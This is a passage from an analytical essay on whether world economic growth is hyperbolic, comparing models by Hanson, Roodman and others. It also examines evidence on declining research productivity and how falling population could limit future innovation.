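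The second test, which didn't depend on dates, compared populations that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age: those of the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island to Tasmania's north-east. If larger populations produce more ideas, the biggest region should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the ranking by size matched the ranking by technology and population density, and everyone on Flinders Island had died out. The match is striking, but it rests on only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate. The bottom of the ranking relies partly on the Tasmanian record, which Vaesen and colleagues dispute.

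### A sequence of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998, revised 2000) proposed that the world economy has had only three modes of growth, each with its own constant rate, and that two changes of mode explain what looks like continuous acceleration. He fitted this model to De Long's series for world output, but replaced its oldest figures with estimates based partly on genetics, which start with about ten thousand people two million years ago.

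In his simpler version, total output is a sum of separate economies. A new mode starts tiny and grows faster than the old one. If farming begins as a thousandth of the economy and doubles every 900 years, it catches up with foraging after about ten doublings, or 9,000 years, during which foraging hardly grows. Overall growth stays slow for most of that time and then speeds up to the farming rate.

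| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed intermediate mode | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The simple sum needed an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time, which corresponds to nothing obvious in history. Hanson preferred a version that lets two modes help each other. If x and y are the sizes of the old and new economies, total output is

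(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson interprets this to mean that farmers competed with hunters for land, whereas industry made farming more productive and farming released workers for industry.

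Both versions fit the data more closely than a hyperbola does, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But a better fit was almost guaranteed, because each version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. A fairer test is how well they predict data that wasn't used to fit them. Using only data up to 1900, the simple sum predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, while the version he preferred predicted only a 22-fold rise. Output actually rose 37-fold.

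Hanson then asked when a fourth mode might arrive. Each mode had grown more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next jump were similar, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. His methods for dating the jump gave dates from 1963 to 2162, and he thought a change within the next century likely if faster modes are possible at all. The abstract of his final version is more cautious and says the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected an economy that doubles every month or faster, with the change taking less than five years.

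The precise estimate of "1.3 to 2.3 weeks" is based on very little evidence. It is extrapolated from the size of three earlier jumps, one of which was from growth in animal brain size to growth in the human population, which are measured in different units. If brain size doesn't belong in an economic series, the estimate depends on only two jumps.

The preferred version can also be tested against growth since 2000. It predicted that the old and new modes would be about equally important in 2020, with growth rising towards a six-year doubling time. Its formula gives growth of slightly over 5% a year between 2000 and 2019, enough to double output in about 13 years. According to Roodman, output took 19 years to double. The simple sum, with its 15-year doubling time, also overestimated growth.

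### Roodman's equation

David Roodman wrote his paper in 2020, while at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, and posted it as a preprint in May 2026. He thought earlier researchers were wrong to draw a smooth curve and treat every chance departure from it as a separate error. A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which affects growth from then on. Over a thousand years, small shocks can lead to very different histories.

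The core of his model is the equation

growth rate of y = s × y^B

where y is gross world product, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. To this he added a small constant rate of decay and random shocks at every moment. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, it follows the simple hyperbola of Kremer's theory. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output has therefore raised the growth rate by nearly half. AI Impacts found a similar relationship in De Long's series, equivalent to a B of between 0.5 and 0.75.

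With any value above zero, output goes to infinity if nothing intervenes. In Roodman's simulations, which start from output in 2019, the median date for this was 2047, and the chance that it would never happen was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That chance is absurdly small because the equation is so rigid, and it should not be mistaken for a probability about the real world.

Roodman's estimates were fairly stable when he changed the data. In four samples, some going back a million years and some using annual figures after 1950, B ranged from 0.43 to 0.63. Tilting the ancient figures up or down by the margin of error that historians assign to them kept the median date between 2043 and 2050. The choice of series made more difference. With data ending in 2000, the median was 2031 on Roodman's series and 2022 on De Long's, and 2022 passed without the predicted event.

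Roodman also checked where each observation fell within the model's predicted range. Most were near the middle, but the exceptions came in runs. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was increasingly high in the range. The 1820 figure was a mild surprise, since the model, when fitted only to earlier data, gave roughly a one in ten chance of an economy that large. From 1960 onwards, each observation was lower in the range than the last. If the errors were random, they shouldn't form a long rise followed by a long fall.

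A simple calculation shows how far the model had drifted from the present by 2019. Ignoring decay and random shocks, the time left before the explosion is

1 / (B × current growth rate)

An explosion in 2047 with a B of 0.55 implies that the economy was already growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. The actual rate was about 3.7%, which doubles the economy in 19 years. Starting from that rate would delay the explosion to about 2068. The equation's overestimate of growth in 2019 therefore brings the forecast date forward by about twenty years.

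The fit was worse still for output per person, which since 1800 has been the better guide to technology. When Roodman fitted the model to income per person, for the world and for France, his median simulated history exploded before 6600 BC. Until about 1800, nearly all growth in total output came from population growth, so a curve fitted to total output mostly describes population over that period. The curve's apparent success over 12,000 years is therefore weaker evidence about technology than it seems.

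### Instability as the lesson

Roodman takes the result as a challenge to the usual assumption that growth settles down, though he doesn't believe that output will be infinite in 2047. Standard growth theory assumes steady growth from the start, because at least one input, such as technology or population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model, and the rest of the economy adjusts to it. Roodman instead let output affect every input: technology, capital, population and skills. In such a model, constant positive growth is almost impossible, because a small increase in any input raises output, which raises all the inputs again.

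For example, two of his simulations began with plenty of people and few other resources, set at 0.03117 times the population figure in one and 0.03107 times in the other. The first economy barely changed for thousands of years and then grew explosively around 1800, while the second decayed. In a third simulation, he included natural resources that renew slowly and that production uses up. The economy took off as the first had, but its growth exhausted those resources and output fell to zero.

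He therefore sees two ways to take the infinity seriously without taking it literally. Output might increase enormously before some limit stops it, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse because growth destroys something it depends on. Either would mean the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. The argument is persuasive against the view that steady growth is the natural state of an economy. It is little help in predicting when steady growth will end, because the same equation did not predict sixty years of slower growth.

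Roodman's model can explain little of his longest data series on its own. When simulations started a million years ago, only one of 99 histories took off, and the calculated chance of never taking off was 98%. Roodman suggests that we may be the lucky case, since only people in a world that took off would be writing about it, or that the model may leave out too much. He says it surely does leave out a lot, and thinks a second problem with the million-year series may be that one set of constants can't describe people both before and after language evolved.

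### Garfinkel's objections and the replies

Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the data from before modern times can't support any such curve. He found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Fitting a precise equation to those figures largely means fitting it to one writer's guess about how populations grow.

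The evidence for acceleration within the farming era is especially fragile. On the figures quoted earlier, there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 190 million in AD 200 and 425 million in 1500. Growth then averaged 0.038% a year up to AD 200 and 0.062% afterwards, so it seems to have sped up. But the true figure for AD 200 could well have been 50% higher, at 285 million. In that case the rates become 0.042% and 0.031%, and growth slowed down.

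Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence that economists had not used. The number of radiocarbon-dated remains from a period roughly indicates how many people lived then, since more people leave more hearths and rubbish. In several regions these counts show a burst of growth after 10,000 BC, which archaeologists often connect with the start of intensive farming. If each region jumped once, at a different time, the world total would seem to accelerate smoothly. He thought a hyperbola fitted the better datasets poorly, and that a single change in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution explained the record at least as well. He also doubted the mechanism, because much early growth came from clearing land and spreading existing crops, with little new invention.

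In reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but argued that discarding them removes evidence on both sides. The remaining evidence is that farming societies grew faster than foraging ones, and industrial societies faster than farming ones. Christiano thought continuous but erratic acceleration explained this more simply than three separate growth rates with two sudden changes. The data are better after 1500, and three clean exponentials fit them badly because the growth rate rose over several centuries instead of jumping.

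He was also unconvinced by the radiocarbon evidence. The supposed turning point came at a different time in each region, and it is usually possible to split a noisy, accelerating series into two exponentials that look convincing. People also leave different remains when they change how they live, so a rise in dated remains may not reflect a rise in population.

Garfinkel answered that nobody should expect a transition spread over several centuries to look like two clean exponentials. American crops such as maize and potatoes also boosted growth unusually between 1500 and 1800. Industrial economies differ from farming ones in so many ways, including their energy sources, education and organised research, that their faster growth can be explained without a long-standing trend. He came to consider the two accounts about equally plausible.

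Karnofsky, who relies on acceleration for his own forecasts, gives it only slightly more credit. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record "a reasonable (though ambiguous) fit", which seems fair. Garfinkel is right that nobody can establish a precise law from figures this poor. But neither he nor Christiano doubts that growth is far faster today than in 1500, or that it was faster in 1500 than among foragers. They disagree about whether this history makes further acceleration the default or whether acceleration would need a new cause as large as industrialization.

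### Why any B above zero matters

Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. Garfinkel defined the hypothesis as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, which means a B of exactly 1. But growth accelerates towards infinity for any B above 0, and Roodman's own estimate was only 0.55. Evidence against a B of 1 may therefore count against Kremer but not against a singularity. Garfinkel agreed that this criticism was valid.

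With the formula above, and a world economy growing at 3% a year, the value of B has these effects:

| B | Growth rate after output doubles once | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 33 |
| 0.55 | 4.4% | 61 |
| 0.25 | 3.6% | 133 |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 333 |
| 0 | 3% | never |

Over several centuries, even the weakest effect in the table matters. With a B of 0.1, growth would rise from 3% to only 4.3% after a century, which most people would call steady, but it would reach 7.5% after 200 years and 30% after 300. Nobody could detect a B that small in the historical record. Garfinkel fitted the same kind of equation to standard population estimates up to 1700 and got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1, but it includes both growth that slows as population rises and growth that explodes.

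Roodman is right that the important question is whether B is above zero, and Garfinkel is right that we can't answer it from the data before 1700. The estimate of 0.55 depends heavily on the contrast between the farming era and the last three centuries, and it can't by itself show whether a continuing law or a single change caused that contrast.

### Refits with recent data

Yakovenko returned to the population curve with data up to 2023. He plotted 1 divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line falling towards zero and makes it easy to see when hyperbolic growth began and ended. From about 1800 to 2000 the points fall almost on a straight line, which would reach zero in 2030, close to von Foerster's date.

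Population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 BC to 3000 BC, doubling about every 1,900 years. It then grew somewhat faster than exponentially until 1700, on a curve that would have reached infinity only in the year 3130. If that curve had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today, a tenth of the actual number. Around 1700 the pace of growth quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. He says the hyperbola applies only after 1700 and that von Foerster was wrong to extend it over all of history.

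This result gives some support to both sides of the earlier dispute. The break around 1700 supports Garfinkel's single transition, while the faster-than-exponential growth before it supports Roodman's B above zero. But the curve before 1700 relies on the same kind of guesswork about ancient populations that Garfinkel criticised, so only the part after 1700 is reliable.

After 2000, the points rise above the straight line because population has grown less than the hyperbola requires. To describe this, Yakovenko used a formula from quantum physics for two lines that approach each other and turn away without crossing. The formula replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline that mirrors the rise and would leave about 5.8 billion by 2062.

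That forecast already looks doubtful. He counts 8.06 billion people in 2023, when population was growing by about 70 million a year. At that rate it would pass his maximum around the end of 2025. He also assumes that the decline will mirror the rise. Data from before a peak can show that growth is slowing, but not how fast population will fall afterwards.

The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev drew a similar conclusion from events rather than population. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), he re-examined two lists of major transitions, from the origin of life to modern technology, in which the gaps between events keep shrinking. Simple hyperbolas fitted both lists very closely and reached infinity in 2027 and 2029. He interpreted those dates as a turning point after which the pace of change will gradually slow. The physicists Anders Johansen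 and Didier Sornette, whom Roodman quotes, had argued in general terms that a singularity in a model marks a change of regime in the real world.

This reading avoids the absurdity of infinite growth, and the slowdown in population growth supports it. But the lists are weak evidence, because they probably favour the recent past, as Asimov's chronology does, and that would make the gaps between entries shrink even if change had been steady. The equation also implies only that the old pattern must stop, which would happen whether growth levelled off, collapsed, or jumped to a very high rate and then hit a limit.

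The projected dates of infinity also depend a good deal on the data:

| Fit | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, AD 1 to 1958 | 2026 |
| Hanson's best hyperbola | Output to 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman, using De Long's series | Output to 2000 | 2022 |
| Roodman, preferred estimate | Output to 2019 | 2047 |
| Yakovenko, earlier curve | Population to 1700 | 3130 |
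| Yakovenko, later curve | Population, 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |

The predicted dates vary even more when they are based on shorter stretches of history. AI Impacts found that extrapolating growth between AD 1 and 500 leads to infinity somewhere between 1700 and 2000, while extrapolating growth between 500 and 1000 leads to infinity in about 2100. Some predicted dates fall near the present partly because growth has been very fast lately, and any accelerating curve that passes through a period of rapid growth must explode soon after it.

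### Steady growth as a passing phase

Neither kind of curve supports a forecast of steady progress. On a hyperbola, the growth rate keeps rising and only looks constant over a short section. In Hanson's sequence, growth rates do stay constant, and can do so for thousands of years, but each period ends when a faster mode takes over. In his preferred version, industry has already multiplied output by more than hunting or farming did, so by his reckoning the industrial mode could end at any time.

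Neither curve predicted the slowdown. World output grew by about 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and has mostly grown by 3% to 4% since. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a popular account of the hyperbolic pattern, shows the world economy's doubling time falling along a nearly straight line towards zero in the early twenty-first century, and dates the break from this trend to 1960. Roodman's equation implied that growth would keep rising after that date, and Hanson's two versions implied that it would hold steady or rise. Both curves need an additional cause to fit the last sixty years. The obvious candidate is the fall in birth rates, which meant that extra income no longer led to a larger population.

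The slowdown could be a pause. Writing for Open Philanthropy, Roodman pointed out that earlier slowdowns had ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. He wrote about whether this one is different: "It's possible, to be sure. But it's impossible to be sure." However, the earlier slowdowns happened while population still responded to better technology. If that link has broken for good, past recoveries are a poor guide, because something else would have to replace population growth for economic growth to accelerate again.

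Even without that mechanism, steady growth isn't the natural thing to expect. By Roodman's figures, American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year on average. If more people produce more ideas, it is odd that such a large change in population growth had so little visible effect on income growth. Roodman knows of no theory that explains constant growth at the frontier as simply as Kremer's explains acceleration. Projecting 1.7% a year for another three centuries extends a pattern that has lasted for two, through large changes in its supposed cause. None of these equations would have produced that pattern.

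## Whether new ideas can keep coming as population growth ends

American income growth held steady while population growth slowed, possibly because the number of researchers kept rising quickly. A country can increase its number of researchers faster than its population by moving a growing share of its workers into research, as the United States did for much of the twentieth century. But that share can't rise forever, and world population will probably stop growing this century. A forecast of 300 more years of steady progress therefore depends on whether progress needs a growing number of researchers or only a constant number.

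### Why steady growth may need more and more researchers

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones, who is not the Jones of *Is Growth Additive?*, published the theory now known as semi-endogenous growth. It holds that lasting growth in income per person depends on growth in the number of researchers. In its simplest form,

growth rate of A = θL / A^β

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, θ is a constant that describes how effective they are, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, research never gets harder. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth that a given number of researchers can produce. If β is 3, it cuts that growth by seven-eighths.

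The growth rate stays constant only if L grows as fast as A^β, which grows β times as fast as A. So in the long run

growth rate of A = growth rate of L / β

Suppose that β is 3 and that technology grows by 1% a year today. To maintain that rate, the number of researchers must grow by 3% a year, which would multiply it by about 8,000 over 300 years. UNESCO counted roughly 9 million full-time researchers in 2018, so the world would need some 70 billion by 2300.

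If the number of researchers stops growing, A³ in the equation rises by 0.03 each year, starting from 1. After 300 years A³ is 10, so technology is at 2.15 times today's level. If the number of researchers instead falls by 1% a year, the yearly additions to A³ also shrink by 1% a year. They can never total more than 3, so A³ stays below 4 and technology stays below 1.59 times today's level.

| Years from now | Researchers grow 3% a year | Constant number | Researchers fall 1% a year |
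|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 7.4 | 1.91 | 1.53 |
| 300 | 20 | 2.15 | 1.57 |
| Eventually | No limit | No limit | 1.59 |

If the number of researchers stays constant, growth slows to 0.1% a year by the end of the three centuries. On the same assumptions about capital as before, income per worker would roughly triple over that period, or at most double if the number of researchers fell.

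### Growth from a constant research effort

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 economics prize with Mokyr, published a more hopeful theory in 1992. In their model, a firm does research because a better product lets it take the market from the current leader, and it then earns profits until a rival replaces it. Each innovation improves the product by a fixed percentage. The growth rate is

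λ × n × ln γ

where n is the number of researchers, λ is the number of innovations each makes per year, and γ is the size of each improvement. If a team makes a product 10% better once every ten years, growth is about 1% a year, and it stays at 1% for as long as the team stays the same size. The next 10% is never harder than the last, which is the case of β = 0 in Jones's equation.

The model also implies that doubling the number of researchers should double growth. Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen about fivefold since 1950 without any such increase in growth. Howitt and others answered that a larger economy also makes more kinds of product. If 1,000 researchers work on 100 products in one generation and 2,000 work on 200 in the next, each product still gets ten researchers and improves at the same rate. On this view,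 growth depends on the share of people who do research, so a stable population could keep growing richer indefinitely.

We can test this answer by looking at individual products. If research effort on a product rises steeply while the product improves no faster than before, ideas for improving it are getting harder to find.

### What happened to research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

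The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of components on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at first. Research productivity, the growth produced per researcher, had fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of about 7% a year. For crop yields, it fell by about 5% a year. For new medicines, research effort rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2015 while research productivity fell about fivefold. The paper also reports declines at most listed American firms.

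Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or about 5% a year. At that rate, the country must double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth steady. Dividing research productivity's rate of decline by technology's growth rate gives an estimate for β of about 3, the figure used in the worked example.

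The estimate of β for chips is the lowest, at only 0.2, even though research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy. Chips improved by about 35% a year, so that fall was spread over many doublings of their power, and each doubling made further progress only slightly harder. Chips were one of the most important technologies of the period, and an economy made up mostly of technologies like chips would slow far less than the worked example suggests.

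The method also has a weakness. Bloom and colleagues calculated β from the gap between research effort and growth, assuming that nothing else had changed. Fort and colleagues later pointed out that an equation like theirs can always match the data if the researcher can choose a new β for every period and industry. The gap is real, but something other than the difficulty of finding ideas could be causing it.

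### Harder to find, or harder to profit from?

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) asked separately whether firms get fewer ideas from their research and whether they grow less from each idea. They used patents to count ideas, and matched American patents to census records of nearly all private firms from 1977 to 2021. Like Bloom and colleagues, they found that research spending had tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

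Patents per dollar of research rose over the period. The increase also appeared in counts of citations by other firms and in counts of only "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. A 10% increase in a firm's research spending went with 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8% more by the 2010s. A test of whether patenting had declined across all firms, after accounting for research spending, showed a significant decline in only two of its 18 versions.

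Patents also stayed at least as closely linked to growth. In firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the late 1970s and 3.7 points faster between 2012 and 2017. But the part of growth that firms' own patents don't explain declined steadily after the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals from using theirs.

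*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) reports a compatible result for American manufacturing. The returns to research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but the paper concludes that innovations must also have become obsolete faster. If every firm's new product quickly makes a rival's product worthless, research can pay well for each firm while adding little to the economy.

The conflict with Bloom and colleagues is smaller than the papers' titles suggest, because the two teams define research productivity differently. Suppose a field has 100 ideas, and ten researchers find one each in a year, so the stock of ideas grows by 10%. Later the field has 1,000 ideas, and ten researchers find two each, so the stock grows by 2%. Fort and colleagues would say that research productivity has doubled, because each researcher finds twice as many ideas. Bloom and colleagues would say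 that it has fallen by four-fifths, because the same number of researchers now produces 2% growth instead of 10%. In Jones's equation, ideas per researcher can rise while growth per researcher falls whenever β is between 0 and 1. Steady growth then still needs more researchers, though far fewer than if β is 3. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that an increase in patents per year doesn't guarantee a faster growth rate of the patent stock.

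Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, and American courts made patents more valuable and easier to defend in the 1980s, which probably encouraged firms to file more. The breakthrough measure partly deals with this. Even so, the study weakens the case for a β as high as 3 more than the case for a β above zero. It also offers a more hopeful explanation of the slowdown, since a government can act against firms that block their rivals but can't fix a shortage of undiscovered ideas.

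The forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that although ideas get harder to find, people also get better at finding them, and that the second effect has generally outpaced the first over the long run. However, the population was growing during that time.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

Another line of evidence looks at what kind of ideas researchers produce. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that scientific papers and patents had become less "disruptive". Their measure, the CD index, depends on how later authors cite a work:

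CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. Suppose eight later works cite a paper but not the older work it built on, two cite both, and ten cite only the older work. The paper scores (8 − 2)/20, or 0.3. A score near 1 means that later researchers no longer needed the older work, and a score near −1 means that the paper reinforced it. Across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, the average score fell steeply. For papers, it fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, although the total number of works rose enormously. That is roughly what we would expect if research were getting harder and growth in the number of researchers were making up for it.

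*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes the decline to errors in the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R must be zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. A fault in plotting software had left about 970,000 papers with that score out of one of the original charts, though not out of the main analysis. Holst and colleagues checked samples of 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references, and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did cite earlier work. Records without references became rarer over time, and excluding them eliminated the decline for papers and reduced it for patents.

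Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline persists after the correction. Using the critics' database without the zero-reference papers, they found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. On the same scale, the size of research teams rose by 28 points and women's share of those teams by 13.6. They also found that the critics' database contained at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries and similar items, as well as 456 *For Dummies* guides, all of which legitimately have no references. Of the 100 papers that the critics had looked up, 48 were also in the database used for the 2023 study, which listed references correctly for 45 of them.

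Missing references probably exaggerated the decline without creating all of it. The critics seem to have moved towards this view. In the title of their critique, published in *Nature* in 2026, they claimed only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline, according to VUB (2026), their university in Brussels. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) listed 105 studies of the question and found that most report a decline, including some that measure the novelty of texts or how often new firms displace old ones. The list is not an independent check, since Park, Leahey and Funk helped compile it and many of the studies share the same few databases.

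Even an undisputed decline would be weak evidence about the value of β, because small improvements that build on earlier work can be very valuable, as they were in making solar panels cheap. The measurements of growth per researcher are more relevant to a forecast. They suggest that β is above zero, though 3 is a pessimistic value rather than a settled one.

### When the population stops growing

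Research effort can grow because the population grows or because a larger share of people work in research. Population growth is running out. Women now have an average of 2.3 children, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* (2024), a summary of the United Nations' projections. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, and more than half of all countries are below that. The UN projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100.

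That increase amounts to about 0.4% a year for sixty years. If the share of researchers didn't change, the long-run rule with a β of 3 would give technological growth of about 0.13% a year.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% probability that population will peak this century, up from about 30% in projections made a decade earlier. Its main projection puts the peak in the mid-2080s, but the peak could come sooner, because that projection assumes fertility will recover somewhat in countries where it is now very low, such as South Korea. Projections beyond 2100 depend mostly on assumptions about how many children people will want.

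In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that world population will keep falling after its peak unless something changes. If women everywhere had an average of 1.6 children, close to the current American figure, each generation would be about 24% smaller than the one before. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, a population of 10 billion would shrink to well under 1 billion, though the decline would start slowly because people live for several decades after having children.

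Spears and Geruso want population to stabilise instead. They argue that one person's discovery can benefit everyone, so a larger population leaves each person better off, and that depopulation would come too late to help much with climate change. They also count 26 countries where women's average lifetime births have fallen below 1.9 since 1950, and say that none has returned to replacement level. The record covers only a few generations, but it counts against assuming that low fertility will correct itself.

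### The empty planet

Growth theorists had usually assumed a constant or growing population. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones modelled one that shrinks at a steady rate. In both kinds of theory, knowledge and incomes then approach a ceiling while the population dwindles towards zero, an outcome he called the "Empty Planet".

The worked example shows why Aghion and Howitt's 1992 theory doesn't escape this. The table uses the same starting point, growth of 1% a year, with different values of β:

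| β | Constant number of researchers, after 300 years | Researchers fall 1% a year, after 300 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 10.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.95 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 1.57 | 1.59 |

If the number of researchers stays constant, the future path of technology depends almost entirely on β. At β = 1, technology rises by the same amount every year, as in Philippon's additive rule. But if the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, technology cannot exceed about 2.7 times today's level, even if ideas never get harder to find (β = 0). The dispute about research productivity therefore matters most if the population is stable, while in a shrinking world the rate at which the number of researchers falls matters more. Halving that rate to 0.5% a year raises the ceiling from 2.7 to 7.4 times today's level when β is 0, but only from 1.59 to 1.91 times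 when β is 3.

In the later version of Aghion and Howitt's theory, researchers spread out over more products as the population grows. Progress can still avoid the ceiling in this version if people abandon products as the population falls. Twenty researchers working on two products would then make as much progress on each as 200 working on twenty. A smaller population might give up some breakfast cereals, but it would be hard to give up sources of energy or medicines, because a world of 1 billion people would suffer from almost as many diseases as a world of 10 billion.

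In the second half of his paper, Jones let people choose how many children to have. Parents consider how a child will affect them, but not what strangers will gain from the child's ideas, so they have fewer children than would be best for everyone. If society corrects for this in time, it can reach what Jones calls the "Expanding Cosmos", in which population, knowledge and incomes all grow without limit. If it waits too long, even the best policy from then on leads to the empty planet. *A shrinking global population could slow technological progress*, a press column republished by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says such models are more useful as illustrations than as literal descriptions of an economy. This seems right, since the formulas hold for any length of time but nobody can know whether fertility will stay below replacement for ten generations.

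### Hanson's innovation pause

Robin Hanson argues in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people use up the easiest ideas first, but a richer world with better technology can pursue more ideas. He thinks these two effects have roughly cancelled out in the past, so growth has been about exponential outside a few jumps between growth modes. If the economy shrinks, the world can pursue fewer ideas, and in his view innovation "grinds to a halt". He expects it to restart only well after fertility has risen again, "plausibly many centuries later".

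His estimate, in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, assumes that the amount of innovation each year is proportional to the size of the world economy. In the notation above, this is a β of 1, with economic output taking the place of researchers. He then imagines two economies that start at the same size. One doubles every D years, and the other halves every H years. However long the shrinking economy lasts, its total output is finite, and the growing one produces the same total in

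T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

years. World output has doubled about every 23.9 years since 1980. If fertility falls to 1.48, population halves every 60 years, and Hanson assumes that output does too. T is then 43 years. He expects growth to turn into decline about 30 years from now, so the world can look forward to as much innovation as 73 more years of ordinary growth would bring. With technology growing by 1% a year, that would roughly double it, compared with the 20-fold rise of the steady-progress forecast over 300 years.

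He puts the range at about 60 to 90 years' worth and the maximum at a century's worth, unless machines as capable as people arrive first and take over the work. The maximum depends heavily on the date of the peak. The table's second row uses his formula with the UN's date, about 60 years from now:

| Growth turns into decline in | Halving time of 30 years | 60 years | 120 years |
|---|---|---|---|
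| 30 years | 58 | 73 | 92 |
| 60 years | 88 | 103 | 122 |

One reader objected that innovation in a smaller economy would slow down without stopping. That is true of any given year, but Hanson is right that the total still to come is limited. If the rate of innovation halves every 60 years, half of all the remaining innovation arrives in the first 60 years after the peak, a quarter in the next 60 and an eighth in the 60 after that. Calling this a "pause" is therefore misleading for the first century after the peak, though fair for later ones.

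### Is innovation proportional to the size of the economy?

Hanson's assumption is hard to test directly because population, output, research spending and knowledge have all grown together for two centuries. A rule that ties innovation to any one of them will fit the record fairly well. The rules would give different predictions if world population were falling, but it has not fallen since the fourteenth century. Japan's population has been falling for more than fifteen years, but the country is a poor test because Japanese firms can use ideas from everywhere else.

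Fort and colleagues' data give the assumption some support. Between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s, American research spending and economic output both roughly tripled, and patents per research dollar rose. The number of patents per year therefore grew at least as fast as the economy.

Their results for individual firms suggest the opposite. In the 2010s, a firm that doubled its research spending got only about 40% more patents. If the whole world behaved like this, halving the economy would cut innovation by only about 28%, and the pause would come later than Hanson expects. Firms may be a poor model for the world, though, since a firm that expands its research can run short of good staff and projects while the rest of the world still has plenty. Under Hanson's rule, a steadily growing economy would also have a constant percentage rate of progress, but American TFP growth has fallen from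 2.5% to about 1% since the late 1940s.

Using output instead of population also matters, because researchers need equipment. Ekerdt (2024), in *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to research inputs other than labour. If that is right, a shrinking but wealthy population could keep up its research for some time by giving each scientist better laboratories and computers. But Growiec, McAdam and Mućk estimate that when research equipment becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers, the amount of equipment per researcher rises by only 7% to 8%. If so, equipment and researchers complement each other, and no amount of equipment can make up for a number of researchers that falls towards zero.

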